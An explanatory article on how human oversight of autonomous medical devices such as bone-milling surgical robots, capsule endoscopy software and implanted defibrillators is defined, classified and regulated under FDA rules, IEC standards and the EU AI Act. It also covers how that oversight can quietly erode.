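# Human oversight of autonomous medical devices and how it erodes

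## What it means for a human to be in the loop

Human oversight of a medical device means that a clinician can approve, watch, correct or stop what the device does to a patient. Devices need this oversight when they can act without someone operating them. Some surgical robots now cut bone along a planned path with no hand on the cutter. Patients can swallow a capsule, a camera the size of a large pill that films the gut, and software selects images for a doctor to review. A defibrillator implanted in the chest detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart out of it, even when no doctor is nearby. Clinicians still have a duty to supervise all of these devices, but they may have no way of noticing an error, or may notice it too late to do anything.

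### In, on and out of the loop

In engineering, a loop is the repeating cycle in which a machine measures something, chooses an action, carries it out and measures again. Three terms describe a person's position relative to that cycle.

A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action or decision until a person approves or performs a step. For example, software can mark frames of a capsule endoscopy video that may show bleeding, but there is no diagnosis until a clinician has reviewed them and recorded one.

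A human is *on the loop* when the machine works by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes one such machine, the TSolution One. It prepares the bone in hip and knee surgery while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool, and it keeps cutting if the surgeon does nothing.

A human is *out of the loop* when no person can intervene between the machine's decision and its effect. An implanted defibrillator, for example, detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers a shock, and the cardiologist learns of it afterwards.

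These terms fit single steps, though people tend to apply them to whole devices. The surgeon is in the loop before the operation, when the robot cannot start without an approved plan, and on the loop an hour later, while the robot cuts. The capsule reader is in the loop for the diagnosis but, in practice, out of it for every frame the software left unmarked, unless the reader opens the full video. A patient who hears that there is a human in the loop therefore learns very little without also hearing which step the human controls.

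### The four functions

A standards document offers a way to name the steps. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, worked with the robotics committee of its sister body ISO on a technical report numbered IEC/TR 60601-4-1. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) is guidance for manufacturers and binds nobody. It separates four functions:

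- **Generate** an option: work out a possible way to reach the goal.
- **Select** an option: choose among the possibilities.
- **Execute** an option: carry out the choice.
- **Monitor** an option: collect data on how the execution is going.

A person, the machine, or both can perform each function. With the bone robot, software generates a plan for the implant and the cut, the surgeon selects the plan to use, the robot executes it, and both monitor the operation. The defibrillator performs all four functions during an emergency, but it can choose only from a short list of treatments that a cardiologist programmed beforehand.

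The working group found that plenty of ordinary equipment already had some autonomy, although it had expected autonomy to be what sets medical robots apart. The finished document includes worked examples for a bone-reshaping robot and an automated external defibrillator, so the same four questions can be applied to devices that nobody would call robots.

### Automatic and autonomous

Writers on medical devices use "automatic" and "autonomous" loosely. The IEC advises manufacturers to avoid "automatic" when describing a degree of autonomy and to use "autonomous" with care. Two groups of researchers have proposed different boundaries between the two terms.

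*The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* (Gumbs, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes autonomous devices from automatic ones by whether the device interprets data before it acts. It compares two powered surgical staplers. One fires when the surgeon activates it, so it is automatic. The other first gauges the thickness of the tissue and will not fire if it is too thick or too thin, so the stapler is weakly autonomous.

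*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, sets a much stricter standard for calling a machine autonomous. It defines an automatic machine as one that behaves predictably and can adjust its settings a little as conditions change, but fails if they change a lot. An autonomous machine copes with a large change by making a new plan.

The smart stapler is automatic rather than autonomous by the higher standard. The implanted defibrillator probably is too, even though Gumbs and colleagues give it as their example of complete autonomy. The defibrillator compares the heart's rhythm with programmed criteria and cannot devise a treatment that is not on its list.

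The distinction that Attanasio and colleagues draw is more useful for oversight. A clinician can check a predictable machine in advance, because its response to given conditions is known. A machine that replans may depart from the plan the surgeon approved, and the further it departs, the less that approval counts as oversight.

### The six levels

Most discussion of surgical robots relies on a single scale instead. Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed it in a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics* (2017), noting that medical robots, unlike self-driving cars, had no defined levels of automation. They offered it as one possible framework "to stimulate discussions". Lee and colleagues later revised it for surgery by specifying who performs each of the four functions at each level.

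| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands. Remote-controlled robots belong here. | No robotic equipment. The surgeon performs all four functions. |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or steadies; the person keeps continuous control. | The surgeon performs all four functions, and the robot helps with executing and monitoring. Remote-controlled robots belong here. |
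| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs a task that the person starts, such as a row of stitches; the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. | The surgeon supplies the plan and selects the action; the robot executes and monitors it. |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the person selects or approves one. The robot can then work without close oversight. | The robot generates plans; the surgeon selects or revises one; the robot executes and monitors it. |
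| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. | The robot generates and selects the plan; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot executes, monitors and makes minor changes. |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human. | The robot performs all four functions without prior approval; the surgeon may still intervene. |

A human is out of the loop when nobody can step in. That is not the case at level 5, where Lee and colleagues leave the surgeon free to step in even though the robot never needs it. A fairly simple device can put people out of the loop if it acts too fast for them to intervene.

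The two columns also disagree at the bottom of the scale. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, copies the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console. Attanasio and colleagues put it at level 0, as Yang and colleagues' definition implies, while Lee and colleagues put robots of this type at level 1. This disagreement matters little, but those higher up the scale are more serious.

### One robot, three levels

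In some hip replacements, a robot mills the cavity in the thigh bone that receives the implant. Software draws up a plan from scans, and the surgeon approves it. The surgeon then shows the robot where the bone lies and watches while the robot cuts.

Lee and colleagues put this machine at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call robotic bone milling to an approved plan "a level-4 action on tissue". *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a review of dental robots, assigns level 2 to machines that cut jawbone to a preoperative plan under a clinician's continuous supervision.

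The robots differ in detail, but everyone in this dispute agrees on what the milling robot can do. Lee and colleagues require more of a level 4 machine, which has to pick the best plan, update it as conditions change and be able to finish without help. Gumbs and colleagues don't claim that the bone mill can do any of that. They describe a programmed sequence and concede that such autonomy is programmed rather than learned.

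The three classifications focus on different parts of the surgeon's job. Lee and colleagues assign level 3 because the surgeon can choose or revise the plan. Gumbs and colleagues assign level 4 because the surgeon supervises the cutting instead of performing it. The dental review assigns level 2 because the clinician sets the task and watches throughout.

In the account by Gumbs and his co-authors, the surgeon "validates" the plan, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 depends almost entirely on what that verb means. A surgeon who compares alternatives and shifts the implant by a few millimetres is doing what Lee and colleagues describe at level 3, while one who only presses "accept" on the single plan the software offers is contributing no more than they describe at level 4. Two surgeons could therefore use the same machine at different levels. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by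 grading each robot on the highest level it is capable of, which keeps the classification tidy but leaves out what surgeons actually do with it.

The same looseness explains at least part of a more public disagreement. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a viewpoint published in the *Bulletin* of the American College of Surgeons in June 2026, Lenworth Jacobs, a professor of surgery at the University of Connecticut, wrote that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4". Lee and colleagues had searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records up to December 2023 and found 49 cleared surgical robots, most at level 1 and none above level 3.

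The two accounts could both be right if a robot has been cleared since then, but Jacobs names none and cites no source for the sentence. He may have had in mind the gallbladder removals he mentions, which an AI-trained robot performed without direct human intervention. In that case he was counting experiments, while Lee and colleagues counted cleared products, but he calls only level 5 experimental. His views are his own and not the College's, according to the disclaimer.

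His summary of level 4 is a robot that "makes decisions under supervision of a human". The bone mill meets a generous reading of that summary, but not the stricter definition, which requires the robot to select the plan and the surgeon only to approve it. Nobody can really check the claim that surgery has reached level 4 until someone specifies what the supervising human must do.

Definitions also change as they pass from paper to paper. In Lee and colleagues' scale, level 4 requires the surgeon to approve the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* presents the same scale but describes level 4 as complete procedures "with minimal human intervention" and omits the approval requirement.

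### Four moments of oversight

Several authors have concluded that a single autonomy score is not enough. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) keeps a six-level scale but adds separate scores for the difficulty of the task and of the surroundings, since moving pegs on a training board is not comparable to stopping a bleed in living tissue. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions because a single label can hide differences in human oversight. One of these dimensions is who sets goals, approves risky actions and can override the system. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, calls for each automated function to come with a stated handover plan, override rights and an accountable supervisor.

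For the purpose of judging oversight there is a simpler question: when can a person affect what happens? There are four possible moments.

| | Setting limits in advance | Approving before | Watching during | Reviewing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cutting bone | The plan bounds where the cutter may go | The surgeon accepts or revises the plan | The surgeon watches the cutter and can stop it | The surgeon checks the cavity |
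| Software sorting a capsule video | The manufacturer or clinic sets how readily the software marks a frame | The clinician confirms a finding before it enters the report | Nobody watches the sorting | The clinician can open the full video |
| Defibrillator giving a shock | The cardiologist programs which rhythms to treat and how | Nobody | Nobody | The cardiologist reads the stored record |

Gumbs and his co-authors say the implanted defibrillator works at level 5 "in all but name", which is a fair description of the shock. But people appear twice in the bottom row. A device can act with nobody in the loop at that moment and still be under supervision, which depends on a cardiologist's foresight and on somebody reading the record.

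Oversight can fail differently at each moment. Limits cover only the situations the clinician thought of. Approval gives the surgeon time to think, but the surgeon is approving a forecast. If the robot has the wrong position for the bone, even a good plan will produce a bad cut.

Watching is the most demanding, because the person has to see the error and react before it does harm. IEC lists the operator's awareness of the situation, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction as separate matters for the designer to consider. It also warns that in aviation, added autonomy has been a major contributor to fatal accidents, though it was often introduced to reduce risk. Review comes too late to stop a shock that the patient didn't need, but it can prevent the next one. For a capsule video, review may come in time, because a tumour that the software missed will still be there a few days later.

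### Erosion and withdrawal

A person can disappear from any of these moments in two quite different ways.

*Erosion of oversight* happens when a human is still required to oversee a machine but becomes less able to notice or change what it does. Suppose a clinic's protocol makes a clinician responsible for reviewing the whole of each capsule endoscopy video. The clinic buys software that marks a few hundred frames, and soon clinicians are given only enough time to view those. The protocol hasn't changed and a clinician still signs every report, but nobody looks at the rest of the video.

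*Withdrawal of oversight* is an open decision, based on evidence, that a human check is no longer needed. Suppose a second clinic has readers go through the unmarked frames of a large number of videos, finds that reading them adds nothing to the diagnoses, and rewrites its protocol so that clinicians read only marked frames. Its clinicians now look at the same frames as those in the first clinic, which believes it still has the check. But the second clinic can say which check it dropped and why, and can restore it if a new version of the software performs worse.

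The defibrillator fits neither description very well. It has to deliver a shock sooner than any doctor could approve it, so there was never an approval step to erode. If Gumbs and colleagues are right that medicine accepted such devices without ever calling them autonomous, there wasn't quite an open decision to accept their autonomy either.

Oversight can also erode because the supervisor loses skill, even if the schedule doesn't change. Yang and colleagues expected that dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline as robots took over more of the handwork. The review *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* concludes that a clinician who moves from doing the task to supervising it must keep enough skill to step in when the machine fails.

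Erosion of oversight is hard to detect from outside because, unlike a withdrawal, it leaves the paperwork in order. An auditor would have to look at behaviour, such as how often surgeons change the plan that the software proposes. Even that figure is ambiguous, because a surgeon who never changes a plan may be working with excellent software or may have stopped reading the plans.

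## What the rules require of the supervising human

An auditor who suspects that oversight has eroded has to compare what the clinician does with what the rule demanded. This can be hard, because some rules demand very little. If a hospital's policy says only that a surgeon must supervise the robot, a surgeon who glances at the monitor twice an hour can claim to comply. A requirement that somebody could actually fail to meet has to settle five things:

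- who supervises, and with what training
- what the device must show that person
- what the person can do, from rejecting a plan to stopping the machine
- how quickly the person must be able to do it
- what record remains afterwards

A rule that settles all five may still require something nobody can do, such as answering an alarm within two seconds from the far end of a ward. So it also matters whether anyone has to prove that ordinary users can do what the rule requires.

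### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices carry low risk and face the lightest controls, Class II devices carry moderate risk, and Class III devices sustain life or carry the highest risk. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper for a public workshop, lists three routes to market.

The most common FDA route to market for surgical robots is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Technical differences between them must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer with no predicate can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies the new kind of device by its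 risk. Later devices can then use it as their predicate. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for Class III devices such as implanted defibrillators.

Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots, all Class II devices. Of these, 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. Only 19, including the three most autonomous, had clinical test data.

The chain of comparisons goes back to laparoscope holders, which hold a camera during surgery. FDA found the early robots equivalent to these holders and put them under its regulation for endoscopes and accessories. It assessed the robots as surgical tools, based on whether they could grasp, cut and stop bleeding in representative tasks. That is a sensible way to assess a tool, but it gives a reviewer little reason to ask whether the surgeon would catch its mistakes.

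### The documents that create the duty

The FDA clears a device, so any duty on a human has to come from the documents that accompany it. The *indications for use* are the official statement of what the device is for, who it is for, and under what conditions. The *labelling* includes the instructions and warnings. *Special controls* are extra requirements, such as particular tests, warnings or training, that the FDA attaches to a type of Class II device.

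The indications for surgical robots describe the supervisor briefly. In March 2002 the FDA cleared the ZEUS, an early competitor of the da Vinci, for surgeons trained in minimally invasive surgery, according to a record republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. Assistant surgeons could also use it under the primary surgeon's direction and "in accordance with hospital's customary practice". The da Vinci Xi is for "trained physicians in an operating room environment" who follow the procedures in its professional instructions. The record for a single-port da Vinci cleared in November 2023 has the same wording.

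None of these statements specifies what the training consists of or how fast the surgeon must react. This does little harm with the da Vinci, because the operation stops when the surgeon lets go of the controls.

Newer devices can come with more requirements for users. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* describes a miniature robot for colon surgery whose users must complete a training programme specific to the device. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in February 2024, and its indications limit it to adults at least five feet tall who weigh at least 100 pounds. The indications are much less exact about the surgeon, who must be a "trained" physician. The mandatory programme makes that requirement more specific, but a certificate of attendance is weak evidence that a surgeon would notice a fault a year later.

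The same kind of document also determines whether software that selects capsule images may replace part of a clinician's reading or only assist with it.

### "Direct and continuous control"

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and clinicians, says that a robotically assisted device is not really a robot because it "cannot perform surgery without direct human control". Lee and colleagues trace a stronger version of this position to 2015, when the agency began to prefer the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots". Under the stronger version, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control to move and activate its instruments, and the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure.

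This describes the da Vinci well, but not a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches. The FDA's records use different language for those machines. Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System* reproduces the agency's definition of the product category, in which robotically controlled tools execute surgical movements "under user supervision". A supervising surgeon monitors the movements and can intervene, but doesn't direct each one. The two statements needn't conflict, since the FDA's page is about machines with a console, but anyone who reads it as a description of all surgical robots will wrongly assume that a surgeon is also guiding the bone cutter.

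The term "user supervision" is also vague. It requires a user but doesn't specify what the user must see or how long they have to react. In practice, manufacturers of the more autonomous robots manage risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the machine will do. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones. In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) also argue that present rules fit lower levels of autonomy, and suggest that more autonomous robots may belong in Class III.

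The FDA could write more detailed labels, but it has limited power to make surgeons follow them. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act preserves a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device on a patient for any condition, within a legitimate doctor-patient relationship, so the FDA says it generally does not regulate the practice of medicine. It checks that manufacturers of surgical robots have adequate training programmes, but it leaves accrediting and supervising surgeons' training to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals.

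The FDA has cleared robots for operations often performed on cancer patients, such as prostate removal, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up, but it has not authorised any robot specifically for treating cancer. Surgeons have continued to use them for that purpose, and the agency has responded with warnings. Similarly, an indication that names "trained physicians" limits what the manufacturer may claim, but the hospital decides who counts as trained.

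### Closed-loop devices and the demand for proof

The FDA has gone much further with closed-loop devices, which measure a body signal and automatically adjust treatment in response. Examples include a machine that adjusts an anaesthetic according to the patient's brain waves and a pump that gives insulin according to blood glucose. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on all five parts of an oversight requirement.

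Manufacturers should first establish whether the users supervising the device will be physicians, nurses, patients or other caregivers, what training they will have, and how closely clinicians can be expected to watch the kind of patient the device is meant for.

The display should show the user which mode the device is in, why it changed mode, how much treatment it has delivered, and whether it is approaching the limit of what it can safely do. The user needs this information because a closed-loop device can hide the problem it is treating. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a device keeps the blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the pressure alarm never sounds. Without the device, the alarm or the need to raise the dose would have alerted someone.

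The supervisor must know how to leave the automated mode, and nothing should impede a safe *takeover*, the moment when they stop the machine or assume control from it. If a sensor comes loose, a drug pump might continue at a preset rate while it alerts the clinician. The clinician then needs to see the doses already given and the recent vital signs, because taking over without them would be guesswork.

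The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time and compare it with the time available before a hazard develops, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. Omitting a fixed number seems right, because a delay that is safe for an insulin pump could be fatal in a ventilator. The device should also log mode changes, user inputs and the number of times a clinician intervened. An auditor checking for eroded oversight would want the number of interventions.

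If the labelling tells users to recognise an emerging danger and step in, the FDA guidance says the manufacturer should supply human-factors test results showing that reliance on the user "constitutes an adequate risk control measure". In these tests, people like the intended users work with the device, and they should receive the same training as real users. The scenarios should be able to reveal *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, and *automation complacency*, reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. If a simulation is too artificial to provoke such errors, the FDA says testing in actual use may be needed.

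This is the most demanding treatment of human oversight among the American rules described here, but it has three weaknesses.

It is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The binding quality-system rules require them to validate their designs but do not specify this test.

The FDA's closed-loop guidance is also narrow in scope. The agency defines a closed-loop device as one that controls a physiological variable such as blood pressure, which excludes robots that mill bone and software that sorts capsule images. The FDA says that parts of the guidance may apply to implants such as pacemakers, but that these raise further considerations. Other devices fall under the agency's general human-factors guidance, which can involve testing critical tasks. Those might well include pressing a stop button, though pressing it on cue is much easier than noticing that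 it needs to be pressed.

The third weakness is timing, because complacency develops as a machine proves reliable, and a test participant who first used the device that morning has had little time to become complacent. The FDA partly recognises this. It says some errors may not be predictable before real use and recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults. It also suggests letting trainees experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions. It does not set a schedule for retesting users once the device has been on sale for a few years.

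### When the software changes after clearance

A manufacturer may want to retrain machine-learning software after the FDA has cleared it, but a significant change would ordinarily need a new submission. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer seek permission for such changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without new submissions. Plans are available on all three routes. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the agency's guidance also covers labelling and explains which changes still need a new submission.

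Such a plan sets limits in advance, much as a cardiologist does when programming a defibrillator. The limits apply to the software, but the clinician's knowledge of it may not keep up with the changes. A clinician who reads capsule endoscopy videos might learn over several months that the software tends to overlook flat lesions, and check for them with extra care. After an update, the software might find flat lesions reliably and miss something else. The plan's three elements would cover that risk only if the manufacturer counted the effect on the supervisor as part of the change's impact.

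### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, duty by duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a separate legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the *deployer*, here the hospital or clinic, to carry out.

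The people assigned to oversee the system must then be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

1. Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
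4. Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The second duty is unusual because it names a specific weakness of the human supervisor, but it requires only that supervisors be able to stay aware of that weakness. A manufacturer could argue that a paragraph in the manual and a slide in the training course are enough. The Act doesn't require the manufacturer to run an experiment to find out whether awareness reduces the bias.

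The fourth duty suits software that makes a visible recommendation. A clinician can override the capsule software when it marks a frame as bleeding, but not when it leaves a frame unmarked and the clinician never sees it.

The fifth duty works well for a bone-milling robot, since the surgeon can stop the cutter and finish by hand. But for a device that keeps a patient alive, such as a ventilator, a safe state usually means continuing in some simpler way, as the drug pump in the FDA's example does.

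Other articles require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters as much as training. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that decisions produced by an AI model could confuse an operating team about who is in charge. High-risk systems must also record logs automatically, and deployers must generally keep these for at least six months.

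Article 14 does not set a time within which a supervisor must be able to act, or explicitly require a test of whether supervisors can do the five things on the list. An assessor could reasonably ask for such evidence because people must be able to oversee the system effectively, but much depends on how assessors interpret "effectively". For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the rules generally require at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but there is no equivalent requirement for medical devices.

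The Act also covers only AI, and its recitals exclude systems that merely execute rules written by people. A defibrillator that compares a heartbeat with programmed criteria therefore probably falls outside Article 14, even though it acts without human involvement.

### A start date of August 2028, and a reform that may overtake it

Article 14 does not yet bind medical devices. Its duties for AI built into regulated products were due to begin in August 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 August 2028. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

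The May agreement also provided a way to limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already covers similar ground. The overlap is only partial for human oversight. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' knowledge and training, but it has no direct counterpart to Article 14 of the AI Act.

A separate reform that could go further is still under negotiation. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Medical Device Regulation, partly to move the rules on AI in medical devices out of the AI Act and into device law. Parliament's health committee has backed removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write tailored AI rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive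 medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human supervision for high-risk devices.

Caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate* reported that Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi defends the move as a gain in legal clarity and has urged negotiators to work quickly. In September 2026, Germany's TÜV association objected in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* to what it called a "sector exit" from the AI Act. Its members make money from testing and certifying products, so they have an interest in strict rules, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

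If the reform passes in this form before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. What the oversight duty requires would then depend on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet adopted.

The proposal would also put some software and active implants in lower risk classes. This could matter because the AI Act counts a device as high-risk only if an outside body must assess it, and most devices in the lowest class need no such assessment. Arnold & Porter do not expect Parliament's draft amendments to move much more software into that class.

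### The IEC standards

Technical standards can supply detail that laws leave out. Manufacturers can generally choose whether to follow these standards, and regulators accept compliance as evidence that a device meets the rules.

IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of closed-loop controllers, and the FDA guidance relies on it throughout. Its clauses cover usability, alarms, logging and fallback modes, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. The FDA also draws on the standard's concept of a *mental model*, the user's understanding of how the device works. The instructions should explain enough for the user to tell when the device is reaching its limits and what to do then. Under a companion standard on alarms, a manufacturer that relies on an alert to control a risk should evaluate that alert as an alarm, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

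Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which covers their basic safety and essential performance. Both standards are written for manufacturers, so they don't prevent a hospital from assigning other duties to the person monitoring the device.

### What the rules leave open

| | Indications for use of surgical robots | FDA closed-loop guidance, with IEC 60601-1-10 | AI Act, including Article 14 |
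|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | A trained physician; the hospital judges the training | Users whom the manufacturer identifies, with their expected training | People the hospital assigns, with competence, training and authority |
| What they must see | Unspecified | Mode, reasons for changes, treatment delivered, approaching limits | Enough to understand the system, detect anomalies and interpret output |
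| What they can do | Operate the instruments | Leave the automated mode and take over | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| How quickly | Unspecified | In time to prevent the hazard; the manufacturer works out the figure | Unspecified |
| What record remains | Unspecified | A log that includes clinicians' interventions | Automatic logs, generally kept for at least six months |
| Proof that the human can do it | Unspecified | Recommended where safety relies on the user stepping in | No explicit test |

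Of the five parts, speed is the most serious omission. A surgeon supervising a bone mill can prevent damage only if an error becomes visible early enough for the surgeon to recognise it and reach the stop control before the cutter does the damage. A manufacturer could measure both how long the error is visible beforehand and how long the surgeon needs to respond. Without those measurements, "the surgeon can stop the robot" might mean that the surgeon can save the bone or only limit the damage.

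None of the rules in the three columns limits how many devices one person may supervise or sets a minimum time for that supervision. A human-factors test with one attentive user and one machine would provide little evidence of how well a clinician can watch four.

The rules require the least proof where a clinician has to notice an error unprompted. Khanna and colleagues recommend training surgeons to recognise a robot's errors and take over, with protocols for switching to open or manual surgery, but even a rule requiring this training would not establish that it works.

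Accident reports are unlikely to make up for missing tests. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems to the FDA, but most reports about surgical robots describe malfunctions such as broken components or image faults. The FDA cautions that reports can be incomplete or inaccurate, and that it is often difficult to confirm from them whether a device caused an injury. It would be even harder to tell from a report that the robot had visibly gone wrong and that the surgeon had ten seconds to notice.

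## Surgical robots that a surgeon watches and can stop

Ten seconds is enough time to stop some surgical robots but far too little for others, depending on how the robot and the surgeon share control. A teleoperated robot copies the surgeon's hand movements. A bounded robot lets the surgeon move the tool, but only within a permitted region. A plan-following robot cuts by itself along a path the surgeon has approved. An image-guided robot chooses each movement based on its camera images.

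| Design | What the surgeon approves | What the surgeon watches | What the surgeon can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated (da Vinci) | Nothing separately; every movement is the surgeon's own | The camera picture at the console | Any movement, by letting go of the controls |
| Bounded | The region where the tool may cut | The tool and the tissue | Any movement, because the surgeon supplies it |
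| Plan-following (TSolution One, AquaBeam) | The plan, before cutting starts | The tool at work, directly or on a monitor | Whatever part of the plan remains |
| Image-guided (SRT-H, experimental) | The start of the procedure | The camera picture and the robot's next step in words | The current movement, or its direction, by a spoken correction |

### The surgeon supplies the movement

The da Vinci keeps the surgeon in the loop for every movement. The console shows a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient, and a computer converts each hand movement into a smaller, steadier movement of the instruments. The robot has no plan for anyone to approve. The surgeon has to watch the instruments to steer them sensibly, so watching isn't a separate job.

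Most patients who have robotic surgery are treated with a robot of roughly this kind, which a surgeon watches and can stop. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) put the number of da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025 at about 3.15 million.

A teleoperated robot can look much more independent than it is. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* describes gallbladder removals on large animals at the University of California, San Diego, using humanoid robots about five feet tall. In one operation, according to the article, two humanoids "finished the operation solo", though surgeons were controlling them remotely. The robots needed recalibrating partway through, and the lag between the surgeon's hand and the robot's remains a problem. Both faults affect how well the robot copies the surgeon's movements,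 so a surgeon watching the instrument has a good chance of noticing them.

A bounded robot also leaves the movement to the surgeon, but limits it with a boundary that engineers call a *virtual fixture* or *active constraint*. In bone surgery, for example, the surgeon might mark on a scan which bone to remove, then show the robot where the real bone lies. As the surgeon pushed the tool, a computer would repeatedly compare its position with the permitted region. The tool would move freely inside the region, and the arm would resist at the edge. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, put such robots at level 1.

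The boundary catches a slip of the hand faster than a person could, but it does not help if it is in the wrong place, for example because the bone has shifted since the surgeon located it. The computer measures the tool against the boundary, so it would continue to show no error, and only the surgeon, looking at the actual bone, could catch the problem.

TMINI, a handheld tool that the FDA cleared in 2023 for knee surgery, comes close to this design. It follows a plan based on a CT scan and automatically compensates for the surgeon's hand movements. Lee and colleagues classify it as level 2.

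### The robot supplies the movement

Surgeons who use TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, have their main chance to influence the cut before it starts, while they can still revise the software's plan.

AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon draws up a treatment map using ultrasound and a cystoscope, a thin camera that enters through the urethra, and the robot steers the jet to follow it. Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 2 and TSolution One at level 3. These levels reflect who does the planning more than how the surgeon supervises the cutting. Once either machine starts, it keeps cutting unless the surgeon stops it, so doing nothing counts as consent.

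The prostate robot may well be harder to supervise than the bone robot, although it has the lower level of autonomy. Bone is rigid, so a surgeon who has checked its position can expect it to stay there unless something knocks it. Soft tissue can shift or change shape while the robot is removing it, so the surgeon has to judge both whether the map still fits and whether the robot is following it.

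Stopping either robot leaves the plan unfinished, and the surgeon may resume it, change it or complete it by other means. Stopping doesn't restore anything the robot has already removed.

### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

The 49 robots that Lee and colleagues picked out of nearly 38,000 FDA records divide by level as follows.

| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
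| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 19 |

The full set of clinical data at level 3 is reassuring, but good patient outcomes do not show whether the surgeon would have caught an error, and these trials may have contained few errors to catch.

The FDA first cleared two of the level 3 robots in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015. By this measure, the highest level of autonomy on the American market did not rise between 2015 and 2023, although the number of level 2 robots grew.

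The other two level 3 robots do fairly narrow jobs. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from the prostate, lets the surgeon change the proposal, and positions a needle guide and a stopper. ARTAS harvests hair follicles for transplants, where a mistake means losing a hair. It partly resembles the image-guided design because it tracks each follicle through a camera and adjusts when the patient moves.

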